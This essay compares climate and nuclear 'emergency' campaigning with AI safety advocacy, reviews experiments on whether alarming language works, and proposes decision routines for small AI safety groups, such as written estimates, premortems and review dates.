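Climate campaigners have debated whether to sound calm or alarmed for much longer than people in AI safety have, and researchers have tested some of their claims. Margaret Klein Salamon, a psychologist who founded the campaign group The Climate Mobilization, made a well-known case for alarm in *Leading the Public into Emergency Mode* (2016). She is a different person from Anna Salamon.

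### The case for alarm

Most writers on climate psychology had warned campaigners that frightening people would cause panic or paralysis. Margaret Klein Salamon replied that healthy adults in a burning house concentrate on getting out or fighting the fire. She wanted climate groups to make the crisis their top priority, put huge resources into it, and tell everyone they were doing so.

Margaret Klein Salamon defines emergency mode as the way people function when they respond optimally to a crisis, and treats panic and paralysis as separate responses. Emergency mode therefore succeeds by definition, and the practical question is how often people who aim for it panic instead. Her version is gentler than the one critics attack in AI risk work, because she expects people in long emergencies, such as cancer or a war, to keep up rest, recreation and close relationships. She also thinks people have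 to feel competent before they can enter emergency mode, which is close to Anna Salamon's point about map quality.

Margaret Klein Salamon's main example is America after Pearl Harbor, when factories switched from consumer goods to weapons. She says Roosevelt set a goal of 60,000 planes in two years and had 229,600 by 1944. In fact, he asked for 60,000 in 1942 alone and 125,000 in 1943, and the factories built about 48,000 and 86,000. The mobilisation missed both targets but was still an enormous success, and anyone could confirm that by counting planes.

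She argues that both alarm and calm are contagious. When a fire alarm goes off in an office, people look at their colleagues to decide whether it's a drill. She thinks that if climate organisations talk calmly about gradual change, the public will conclude that nothing urgent is happening. Anna Salamon saw this contagion as a reason for caution, because false emergencies can spread the same way.

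Many campaigners took up the language. The 2019 edition of the paper says that new groups had largely adopted its recommendations, though its author is not a neutral judge of that. The parliaments of Britain, Ireland, Canada and France declared climate emergencies within a few months. The European Parliament followed in November, according to openDemocracy's *Climate emergency*. By 2021, nearly 1,500 governments had done so, according to *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene*.

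### What the critics feared

The geographer Mike Hulme objected in *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (2019) that emergencies create "states of exception", in which governments can suspend normal politics and threaten constitutional rights. A few writers had asked for something like this, including the scientist James Lovelock, who wanted to suspend democracy to fight a war on emissions (Bennett School, 2021). Hulme also could not see how anyone would undeclare a climate emergency, since only meeting the carbon targets decades later would justify ending it.

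Hulme worried even more that one goal would crowd out the rest. He asked why antimicrobial resistance and inequality don't count as emergencies. Carbon emissions are a proxy for global temperature, which is a proxy for regional weather, which is a proxy for how well people live. A government that watches only emissions can hurt people while meeting its target. His example is the carbon tax that President Macron abandoned in 2018, which had looked well designed for an emergency.

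Hodder and Martin (2009), in *Climate crisis?*, thought emergency talk could let campaigners with the most ambitious targets accuse everyone else in the movement of selling out and treat internal democracy as a luxury. They also thought it would lead campaigners to rely on governments, which Hodder and Martin considered the least reliable supporters, instead of building the popular support they needed.

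*Climate Emergency Hazard*, a published reply to Hulme, accepted that the risks were serious but argued that they were worth taking, because climate change involves so many decisions that the world could hardly focus only on emissions for long.

Other critics objected to deadlines in particular. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, traced the slogan that the world had "12 years" to act. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel, estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Headlines took the early end of that range and turned it into a deadline for avoiding catastrophe. (The IPCC also found that emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 in scenarios that keep warming near 1.5°C, which is a better reason to care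 about 2030.)

Asayama and colleagues feared that people would stop believing climate scientists when the deadline passed without a disaster. They also thought politicians who couldn't meet the deadline might extend it, for instance by letting temperatures overshoot and promising to bring them down later. They based this second worry partly on Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir's 2012 games. The finding about borrowing that it draws on held up when the games were rerun, though results from quiz contestants may not apply to governments.

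Emergency talk may also make risky technical fixes look acceptable. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, without reducing emissions. Asayama and colleagues describe it as borrowing time that people can repay only by removing carbon from the air on a large scale. If they never do, they must reflect sunlight indefinitely. AI safety has a fairly close parallel. A company could restrain an untrustworthy AI with monitors while it works on alignment, which is sensible if the work gets done. If it doesn't, the company will depend on the monitors for as long as it keeps building more capable systems.

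Patterson, Wyborn and colleagues (2021) reviewed this literature in *The political effects of emergency frames in sustainability* and concluded that emergency framing can help or harm. According to Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies*, they thought it could give new groups a platform, as the school strikes did, or overwhelm people with fear and guilt until they do nothing. It could speed up decisions, or cut short the "puzzling" by which politicians find solutions that people will accept. They expected less danger in robust democracies than in polarised or authoritarian countries. The list is useful, but campaigners can't tell from it which effects to expect.

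### What the declarations did

The declarations have mostly disappointed their supporters without confirming the critics' worst fears. The British House of Commons approved its emergency motion on 1 May 2019, and in June Britain legislated for net-zero emissions by 2050. The process that led to this law was under way before the vote. Ministers had asked their official advisers about such a target in October 2018, and the advisers published their answer the day after the motion. The protests may still have made the law easier to pass.

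Elsewhere it's hard to find much effect from climate emergency declarations, good or bad. The world emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 2019. Britain, France, Ireland and Canada have all held elections as usual since their declarations. The declarations were largely symbolic, so they are a poor test of what governments would do with real emergency powers.

A better example came from the opposite side in January 2025, when President Trump declared a national energy emergency to speed up energy projects. His order left wind and solar power out of its definition of energy. He didn't need climate campaigners to give him the idea, but the order shows that campaigners who want a government to claim emergency powers can't choose who uses them. An official who accepts that AI is an emergency could respond by slowing its development, or by paying for a crash programme to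 build it before China does.

### Testing the words

In *Upping the ante?* (2021), Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart tested whether emergency language influences people. They showed participants mock Twitter news posts that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" and covered the effects of climate change, responses to it, or both. According to Grist, more than 2,300 people took part.

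The choice of term did not affect people's fear, hope, support for climate policies, confidence that people can solve the problem together, or intention to act politically. "Climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and newsworthy. The subject of the posts mattered more. People who read about the effects of climate change felt more fear, less hope and less confidence that people can solve the problem together than those who read about action against it.

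Later and larger studies also found little benefit from stronger words. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* reports two experiments with 6,132 people in total, the first in 63 countries and the second in the United States. None of the ten terms tested, including "global boiling", changed how willing people were to act. *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* reports a national American experiment that assigned 5,137 people to one of five terms. Its researchers wrote in The Conversation (2024) that Americans were more familiar with, and more concerned about, "climate change" and "global warming" than "climate crisis" or "climate emergency".

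The evidence that strong words backfire with particular groups is weak. Hung and Bayrak (2020), in *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling on reactions of the Taiwanese public*, surveyed 1,892 people by telephone. They asked half about "climate change" and half about the "climate crisis", and found no significant difference on any of 13 questions. Across ten subgroups, they found eight significant differences, some of which they called backlash. But ten subgroups and 13 questions make 130 comparisons, and at the usual standard of significance, about six or seven would look significant by chance.

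Five of the eight differences also came from questions about how often people discussed the subject or looked for information about it. A word heard during a phone call can't change how often someone talked to their friends last month. Men who heard "climate crisis" may have counted fewer of their conversations as about a crisis.

These experiments don't refute Margaret Klein Salamon, because they changed a word or two in a short message and measured the response immediately. She expects people to respond when leaders they trust visibly act as if there were an emergency. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that Feldman and Hart left open whether years of emergency language might build support or make some audiences stop paying attention. But the experiments do show that campaigners gain little from choosing a more alarming word, and that a story only about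 danger can reduce people's faith in doing anything about it.

Experiments on alarming messages about AI are scarcer. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, about immediate harms such as biased systems, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. These results count against many critics' claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms.

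The experiments are evidence that catastrophe doesn't crowd out other subjects, at least in people's minds shortly after they read a headline. It could still do so in legislatures, which have limited time for debate, and in foundations, which have limited money. The experiments also don't show whether concern leads anyone to act. ControlAI's campaign gave British politicians a warning and something specific to sign, and the climate evidence suggests that the request may have mattered as much as the warning.

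### Tonnes and thresholds

Warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, and people emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. If the world makes all its cuts five years late, it therefore adds about

5 × 40 × 0.45/1,000 = 0.09°C.

That would harm many people, but it wouldn't make further cuts pointless, because 1.8°C is better than 1.9°C. This is why Asayama and colleagues call the cliff edge an illusion, and it is their best argument against deadlines.

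People who fear an AI takeover usually expect something like a threshold after which safety work is worthless. So critics of emergency mode can't simply borrow the argument against climate emergency rhetoric, and defenders of speed have a much better reason to hurry than climate campaigners do.

Since nobody knows where the threshold is, though, working towards it is more like cutting emissions than it first appears. Suppose the world needs some unknown amount of safety work before AI reaches a dangerous level, and every amount from 1 to 100 units is equally likely. Each unit finished in time then reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If a group promises 50 units by 2028 and manages 40, the 41st still reduces the risk as much as the first. People who declare that it is already too late would be making the same mistake as someone who gives up on cutting emissions once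 warming reaches 1.5°C. Unlike people working on AI risk, however, climate campaigners can keep going after things go badly.

Climate scientists also agree on what they are measuring. Several independent groups track global temperature, so someone who doubts the 12-year slogan can check it against their figures. AI forecasters have no shared measure like this, so a public deadline for AI depends much more on which forecaster the campaigner trusts.

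### When the date passes

Suppose a campaigner correctly says there is a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2028. There is a 70% chance that no catastrophe happens by then and she looks as if she cried wolf. If one does happen, there may be nobody left to hear that she was right. The public will therefore mostly see AI warnings that seem to have failed, even if the people making them are perfectly calibrated. Valentine's 2028 review date has the same problem. The campaigner can reduce the damage by giving the probability along with the date, but "a 30% chance by 2028" is less memorable than "two years left", and other people may leave out the probability when they repeat the warning.

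History gives some idea of how much a movement suffers when its deadline passes without catastrophe. Hodder and Martin recall that Helen Caldicott, a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons, told audiences in mid-1980, "We have six months to save the world." She meant that Americans had to stop Ronald Reagan from winning the presidency in November. He won, the catastrophe did not happen, and two years later millions of people marched against nuclear war.

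Climate campaigners have also set deadlines that passed. In 2009 Prince Charles said the world had fewer than 100 months to act, a period that ended in 2017. Some Arctic specialists had predicted that summer sea ice would disappear before 2013, but it was still there a decade later. In October 2018 Hulme complained in *Against climate emergency* that people had called for climate emergencies many times before, and noted that a petition for one had fewer than 8,000 signatures. Within a year, several national parliaments supported the idea.

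Missed deadlines don't seem to stop a movement from growing. New supporters may never have heard of the old date, or may not care. The movement probably loses credibility with people who do remember, such as officials, scientists and opponents looking for an example. Hodder and Martin think Caldicott's exaggerations drew many people in and alienated others. For AI, the people alienated may matter more, because a fairly small number of experts and officials currently decide how companies test and release models.

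### What alarm does to a movement

The movement against nuclear war is in some ways a better comparison for AI than climate change is, because a nuclear war would probably be sudden and could start at any time. Hodder and Martin stress that within a decade of the great marches of 1982, most peace organisations had only a few core campaigners left, although thousands of warheads remained. They blame crisis framing for drawing people into short-term protest and away from building something that would last.

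Hodder and Martin's explanation is plausible but incomplete. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, and the world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 to around 12,000 in recent years. Many marchers may have stopped protesting because the danger had fallen. Hodder and Martin say the underlying problem remained much the same, but elsewhere they concede the risk seems lower than at the height of the cold war. Their point holds better for the years since, when the danger has persisted and few people have marched.

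Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, worried in 2023 that public campaigning would make AI safety more like the environmental movement, anxious and suspicious of technical progress. He was writing during a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI development. Some people dismiss useful safety research as a way for companies to look responsible, and Ngo compared them to environmentalists who oppose nuclear power or carbon capture because it might make people feel better without solving the "real problem". He also thought the field had already begun to reward displays of pessimism. He believed people do their best research when the problem fascinates them, and that a depressing culture makes this harder.

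Ngo's readers raised good objections. One pointed out that anyone could tell the opposite story, in which researchers make slow progress on pleasant technical problems while campaigners win laws and hundreds of billions of dollars for clean technology. Another knew climate activists who gave up flying and driving and hardly mentioned it, which made them more convincing when someone asked. A third said people could accept what activists get right and reject what they get wrong. Readers also asked Ngo to say in the post that he worked at OpenAI, because the company had an obvious interest in the outcome, and he did.

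Ngo granted that climate activists had been good at raising money for renewable energy. But he thought alignment would be harder to speed up this way, because its measures of success are much less clear, money is less of a constraint and the target changes faster. If he is right, AI campaigners have more reason than climate campaigners to protect the culture of the people doing the research. This is a weaker argument against campaigning for slower development, which would also give those researchers more time. His claim about activists' psychology is mostly an impression, and neither he nor his critics offered data on whether activists reason worse than other people in the field.

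Hodder and Martin also point out that campaigners who said people must stop nuclear war or lose everything had no plan for a limited exchange that killed thousands, or a few million. They compare this to a fire brigade that warns everyone about fires but never prepares to fight one. After a small nuclear war, governments might crack down on dissent and build more weapons, or an outraged public might force them to disarm, and prepared campaigners could make disarmament more likely. An AI accident could similarly kill many people without ending civilisation. Organisations that have talked only about extinction might then have nothing ready to propose when politicians would be unusually willing to listen.

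## Practices that protect deliberation

If a serious AI accident leads politicians to ask for proposals, safety organisations will have to make decisions within days. It will be too late by then to become rested or calm, but organisations can agree beforehand on how they will decide. Several routines take so little time and effort that people can keep them up even in a bad week. Few have strong evidence behind them, and hardly anyone has tested them on people who work on AI risk.

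### Writing before talking

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%. Kahneman and his colleagues call this unwanted variation "noise". They recommend countering it with "decision hygiene", routine procedures that reduce error without anyone knowing in advance which error is present, just as surgeons wash their hands without knowing which germs are on them.

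Kahneman, in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Interview with Daniel Kahneman* (2022), called independence the "real deep principle" of decision hygiene. In practice, everyone writes down an estimate before anyone speaks. Suppose five colleagues each estimate the chance that a bill would do more good than harm, and each is typically wrong by 20 points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by 20/√5, or about 9 points. If the director speaks first and the others drift towards her view, their errors become correlated. With a correlation of 0.6, the typical error of the average is

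20 × √(0.6 + 0.4/5) = 16.5 points,

so the five of them do about as well as one and a half independent people.

Writing separately doesn't remove errors that people already share. If all five members of a group have read the same forecasts and worry about the same things, they need someone from outside the group more than they need a sixth colleague.

People also tend to form an overall impression early and then judge the details to fit it. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an excerpt from *Noise*, sets out a remedy. The group splits the decision into parts and judges each as independently as possible, comparing it with similar cases where it can. It then reviews these judgements one at a time in the meeting, and nobody gives an overall view until the review is finished.

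The best support for this comes from hiring. In the 1950s Kahneman, a psychologist in the Israeli army, had interviewers score recruits on six traits, one at a time. The scores predicted soldiers' performance better than the old unstructured interviews had, though still only moderately well. The interviewers' gut ratings were also useful, provided they came after the trait scores. But the army could check its predictions against thousands of soldiers, and nobody can check endorsements of AI laws that way. Separate estimates take perhaps half an hour, so the statistical argument is enough to justify them. The full protocol takes each person several hours, and the case for using it on one-off strategic choices rests mostly on an analogy with hiring.

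### Imagining the failure

A group that has agreed on a plan becomes overconfident, and members with doubts keep quiet. Gary Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) describes a way to draw out these doubts. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. They spend a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all have been read. In one session, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

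In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the experimenters didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein says the experiment showed a 30% improvement in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for future outcomes, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that this overstates the result.

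Later tests did measure quality. Collins describes one in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the experimenters knew what had gone wrong. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that ran a premortem found more risks that a panel judged both creative and plausible, and were better at spotting the surprises that had occurred in the real project.

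A premortem may still help when people are rushed. *Improving Planning*, a master's thesis, tested 52 army cadets on six field exercises with tight time limits. With a premortem, teams committed fewer fouls, fixated less on one approach, and took no longer overall. The premortem has also been compared with asking people to imagine the worst case. In one experiment the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, and in another the premortem produced more reasons.

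The most awkward result comes from *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi and two colleagues, 2021), which reports four studies with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, as it should, but it also made them blame more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck and the weather. They did no more than other participants to improve their results.

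An AI safety group could easily blame failure on outside events, since "the government changed" and "a company ignored us" are always plausible reasons. A sensible safeguard would be to ask each person for at least one mistake of the group's own, and to end the session by changing the plan and making someone responsible for the change. Nobody seems to have tested this. For small decisions, working alone may be good enough. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found no significant difference between individuals and groups, although they had only 43 students.

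### Decisions that people can undo

An hour of deliberation is worth much more on some decisions than others. In his letter to Amazon's shareholders for 2015, Jeff Bezos distinguished decisions that can be reversed from those that can't, and argued that reversible ones should be made quickly. He thought large organisations tend to use the slow process suited to irreversible decisions for reversible ones too.

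Suppose the right choice is worth 10 units and the wrong one is worth −10, and a week of thought raises the chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 70%. If the choice is final, the week is worth 2 units. If the mistake soon becomes obvious and can be corrected with a loss of only 2 units, the week is worth 0.2, because someone who chooses wrongly still ends up with 8.

Sorting decisions by reversibility takes a few minutes. The evidence for it is mostly this kind of arithmetic plus managers' anecdotes. The calculation also assumes that people notice their mistakes, so reversibility is worth little without a review. A safety group can in principle cancel a research programme at any time, but if no result would lead it to cancel, the decision is permanent even though the group believes it is temporary.

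### Dates and conditions

Directors keep funding their own failing projects partly because they get to decide afterwards what counts as failure. To prevent this, they can write down at the start what results they expect, by when, and what they will do if those results don't appear. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared ways of getting people to give up on a losing investment. One that helped was setting a minimum result in advance and agreeing to change course if the investment missed it, though the participants had no salaries or reputations at stake.

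The note takes ten minutes to write and the review perhaps an hour. Choosing the date is harder, as Valentine found when he proposed 2028 to people whose forecasts were mostly later. By a good date, the evidence should differ depending on who is right. That might be the day a committee publishes its amendments to a bill, or the third experiment in a research agenda, whenever that happens.

Someone other than the original decision-maker also needs to check the written condition, because the decision-maker can always find reasons to extend the deadline.

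### Someone who isn't fighting the fire

Californian fire services developed the incident command system after the wildfires of 1970, when agencies struggled to work together. Under a single commander, an operations section deals with the fire as it is now. A separate planning section collects reports, works out where the fire is heading, and drafts the plan for the next shift, usually 12 or 24 hours ahead.

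A small organisation can copy the relevant part of this by excusing one person from the urgent task. That person keeps a list of what the others have dropped, asks each day whether the emergency effort is still worth it, and prepares the next day's choices. In a group of five, this removes a fifth of the labour when it is most needed, but it also guards against the firefighting spiral that Repenning described.

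American emergency services have used the system for decades, so it is clearly workable. However, similar incidents with and without it have rarely been compared, and planners can forecast the movement of forest fires better than they can forecast AI policy. The planner also has to talk to the people doing the work, or his plans will be out of date. Rotating the job every few days would help with that and give more people a chance to rest.

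### Time off that nobody can borrow

Poor players in the scarcity games did better when the rules stopped them from borrowing. Leslie Perlow, who had earlier watched an Internet start-up fall into the speed trap, tried a similar restriction with management consultants.

*Making Time Off Predictable* (Perlow and Porter, 2009) describes two trials at the Boston Consulting Group. In the first, four consultants working for an important new client each had to take a full day off in the middle of every week, without checking email. The firm added a fifth consultant, so that five people working 80% of full time did the work of four. In the second, each member of a busy team had to stop work at six o'clock on one scheduled evening a week, and the firm added no extra staff.

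The consultants resisted at first. Some felt guilty whether or not they took the time off, and worried about promotion. Still, they took 90% of the days off and 98% of the evenings off in the week they were due. Ten more teams then tried the evening off. After five months, people on time-off teams rated their work 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than other consultants rated theirs, on every measure from job satisfaction to value for the client. All of them wanted their next project to run the same way, and so did 76% of the rest of the office.

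The teams also met every week to discuss how they were working. At one meeting, consultants began to mention doubts about how far the client accepted their advice, and found that each had separately noticed the same thing. The team then changed its approach. This is very close to what Raemon says people lose without slack, but it came out of a conversation, so the trial doesn't show whether the free time or the meeting led to the change.

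Perlow and Porter's experiment has other weaknesses as evidence. They chose the first teams themselves, consultants rated their own work, and full-time facilitators supported the ten later teams. Knowledge at Wharton calls it a "modest experiment". It does show that people in a demanding job can take an evening off each week without losing the client, but not that they made better decisions as a result.

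Rationalists have a stricter version. In 2017 Mowshowitz advised readers to arrange their lives so that they must have slack, and recommended *Sabbath Hard and Go Home*, an essay by Ben Hoffman. Hoffman thought the Jewish Sabbath useful partly as an alarm. A person who can't stop for one day a week, because she has prepared nothing or can't afford to stop, learns that something is wrong with the other six. Jewish law also makes a narrow emergency exception, letting people break the Sabbath to save a life.

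A weekly day off takes a seventh of the week from someone who works all seven days and almost nothing from someone who already takes Sundays off. The evidence consists of personal reports, but the alarm is still a good idea because it requires nothing extra and warns people before they collapse.

### Keeping a reserve

A reserve team of a few people could respond to something like the attack on Hugging Face while everyone else carries on with their own work.

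In *Case for emergency response teams* (2022), Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech proposed a reserve of 30 to 50 people who could switch to working on an emergency at two days' notice. A dormant organisation would keep money, contracts and managers ready, and one person would watch for a clearly specified trigger. The reservists would train together for 7 to 14 days a year. For 40 people at ten days each, that is 400 working days, or nearly two years of one person's labour. The proposal drew on a COVID research effort that had often run short of project managers. Kulveit and Leech thought the effort would have gone better if its members had trained together first.

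That proposal never came together. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, revived it in a cheaper form as Sentinel. He recounts in *History and origins of the Sentinel project* that most of the original volunteers disappeared during the handover. He and a collaborator then parted ways, partly because the collaborator wanted democratic decisions and Sempere preferred rapid delegation. Sentinel got two parts running, a team of forecasters to raise the alarm and a reserve of nine people to act on it. The forecasters anticipated the Iranian strikes on Israel a week ahead, and Sentinel partly convened the reserve around them. The reserve learned how to assemble faster but took no action.

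On Manifund's *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team* page, Nuño Sempere wrote that he felt much better about detecting an invasion of Taiwan in advance than about responding to it. By November 2025, he and Rai Sur were calling their old reserve "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable" in *Sentinel*, and said a lack of money had led them to give emergency response less attention. They wanted $45,000 for three drills and $150,000 a year for someone to run the response.

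Monitoring is easier to fund and evaluate than readiness to respond, and a reserve without a specific job may have nothing to do in an emergency. AI safety organisations might do better with reserves that have narrow jobs, such as three engineers who have agreed to examine any serious incident, or a lawyer who keeps a draft bill up to date.

### Seventy-two hours to endorse a bill

At nine on Monday morning, a legislator's office might ask a five-person policy group to endorse an AI bill by nine on Thursday. Endorsing the bill is harder than commenting on its drafting, because the group has to judge the bill's overall effect. An endorsement is also hard to undo, whereas a group that stays silent can usually endorse later.

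| Hours | What the group does |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Confirms that the deadline is real, names who will decide, and agrees on four questions about the bill |
| 1–9 | Everyone reads it alone; one person calls a lawyer and a critic of the bill |
| 9–24 | Off |
| 24–28 | Everyone answers the four questions in writing, then gives a probability that endorsing does more good than harm |
| 28–33 | One person lists the biggest disagreements; two others check the disputed facts |
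| 33–48 | Off |
| 48–50 | The group discusses the questions one at a time |
| 50–51 | Premortem |
| 51–54 | Everyone revises their estimate privately; the director decides |
| 54–56 | The group writes its statement and the review note |
| 56–72 | Spare, in case the text of the bill changes |

Suppose the first estimates are 80, 75, 70, 65 and 30%. The 30% comes from the newest employee, who has noticed that the bill would override stronger laws in several states. If the director had opened with her 80%, he might not have mentioned this. In the premortem, two people independently write that a committee removed the outside audits while the group's name stayed on the bill.

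The group endorses the bill on condition that the audits stay in, and publicly asks for the override to be removed. Under the review note, one employee must reread the bill on the day the committee reports, or after 90 days if it hasn't reported by then. If the audits have been removed, the group withdraws its support. Withdrawing will be less embarrassing because the group's public statement included this condition.

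With only six hours, the group should spend the first few minutes asking for more time. If the answer is no, it picks the two questions that matter most and reads only the relevant sections, finishing about two and a half hours in. Each person then takes half an hour to write down a probability and the best reason against their own view. The group spends 50 minutes on the widest disagreement and 15 on a premortem. The director decides just after the fourth hour, which leaves time to write the statement.

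The group has dropped the lawyer, the critic, the fact-checking, the other two questions, the second round of estimates and two nights' sleep. It keeps the separate estimates, the short premortem and the review date because together they take about an hour. It should also require stronger reasons before endorsing the bill, since it has read so little and can still endorse next week. If it doesn't understand who the bill covers, it can praise the parts it has read without endorsing the whole bill.

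### Is procedure a luxury?

In the three-day version, the framing, written views, premortem and review note take about seven extra hours per person, which people in a hurry may feel only calmer organisations can spare. Twenty such decisions a year would take each person 140 hours, or about 8% of a working year.

Suppose the group's endorsements do good 55% of the time and equal harm the rest of the time, and the value of its year depends on them. The procedure is then worth doing if it raises the 55% to about 55.5%. That is a small improvement, but nobody has shown that these routines achieve it for decisions like this one.

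Surgery offers a better test of short procedures under pressure. A 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals adopted a 19-item safety checklist. But when hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists, researchers found no significant fall in deaths. One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist called for, though Ontario hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent. A short procedure may help a lot, but people have to take it seriously.

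Procedure can coexist with speed. The firms in Eisenhardt's study that decided quickly had agreed beforehand how to resolve disagreements. The objection that procedure is too slow does hold for one kind of emergency. When intruders are inside the network, nobody should collect independent written views on whether to disconnect it.

### Procedure as a way of not deciding

A wartime American manual for saboteurs advised them to refer all matters to committees for further study, and to make the committees as large as possible. Well-meaning people can obstruct their own work in the same way. A frightened group, for example, may find it more comfortable to produce another round of estimates than to publicly endorse a bill.

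Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, recommend premortems for American defence strategy and say they have used them successfully many times. They warn that participants can use a premortem to water down a plan, or to drag out the process in a futile attempt to remove every risk, and that a plan with very little risk may have little upside. Opponents inside the government can also quote the list of possible failures against the plan, so Miller and Rosenblum ran premortems in trusted groups and without written records. This protects the plan, but nobody else can check whether the premortem improved it.

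The 72-hour group has some protection because it named a decider and a deadline in the first hour. It can add a default, such as "no endorsement unless the director says yes by Wednesday afternoon", so that delay has a known result. If the default is always "no", though, a timid group can let every deadline pass and call it caution. It should put its refusals through the same review and ask which of them it regrets. It should also set a condition for extra rounds of deliberation, such as having whoever wants one name a fact it might turn up that would change the decision.

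### What AI safety organisations have tried

CFAR taught workshop participants a form of premortem it called Murphyjitsu, in which people imagine that a plan has failed, fix the most likely cause, and repeat until failure would surprise them. Many people in AI safety learned it there. No published study isolates its effect on their decisions.

Open Philanthropy asked its staff to attach dated predictions to grants, and in 2022 it published how several hundred of them had turned out. The stated probabilities were roughly right on average, but only a little more informative than saying 50% every time. The predictions covered all the foundation's causes, and the exercise measured forecasting, not the quality of the grants. Still, most organisations have published less. Sentinel also scores its forecasts, though its founders admit they don't know what to compare the score with. It has no equivalent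 measure for its reserve.

The AI companies' promises to pause have been the largest test of fixing conditions in advance, and even Anthropic has loosened its own. A company has very little holding it to its original choice if it writes the condition, judges whether it has been met and can rewrite it at any time. Small groups have the same problem with their review notes, although a funder or another organisation could keep a copy and ask about it on the review date.

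No AI safety organisation appears to have published a controlled comparison of any of these practices. A funder that makes 100 grants a year could run one with little extra work. It could choose 50 at random for separate written estimates and a premortem, decide the rest as usual, and record how long each decision took. A year later, reviewers who don't know which grants got the extra steps could count how many projects had changed course after bad news, and how many of the problems that arose had been written down at the start.
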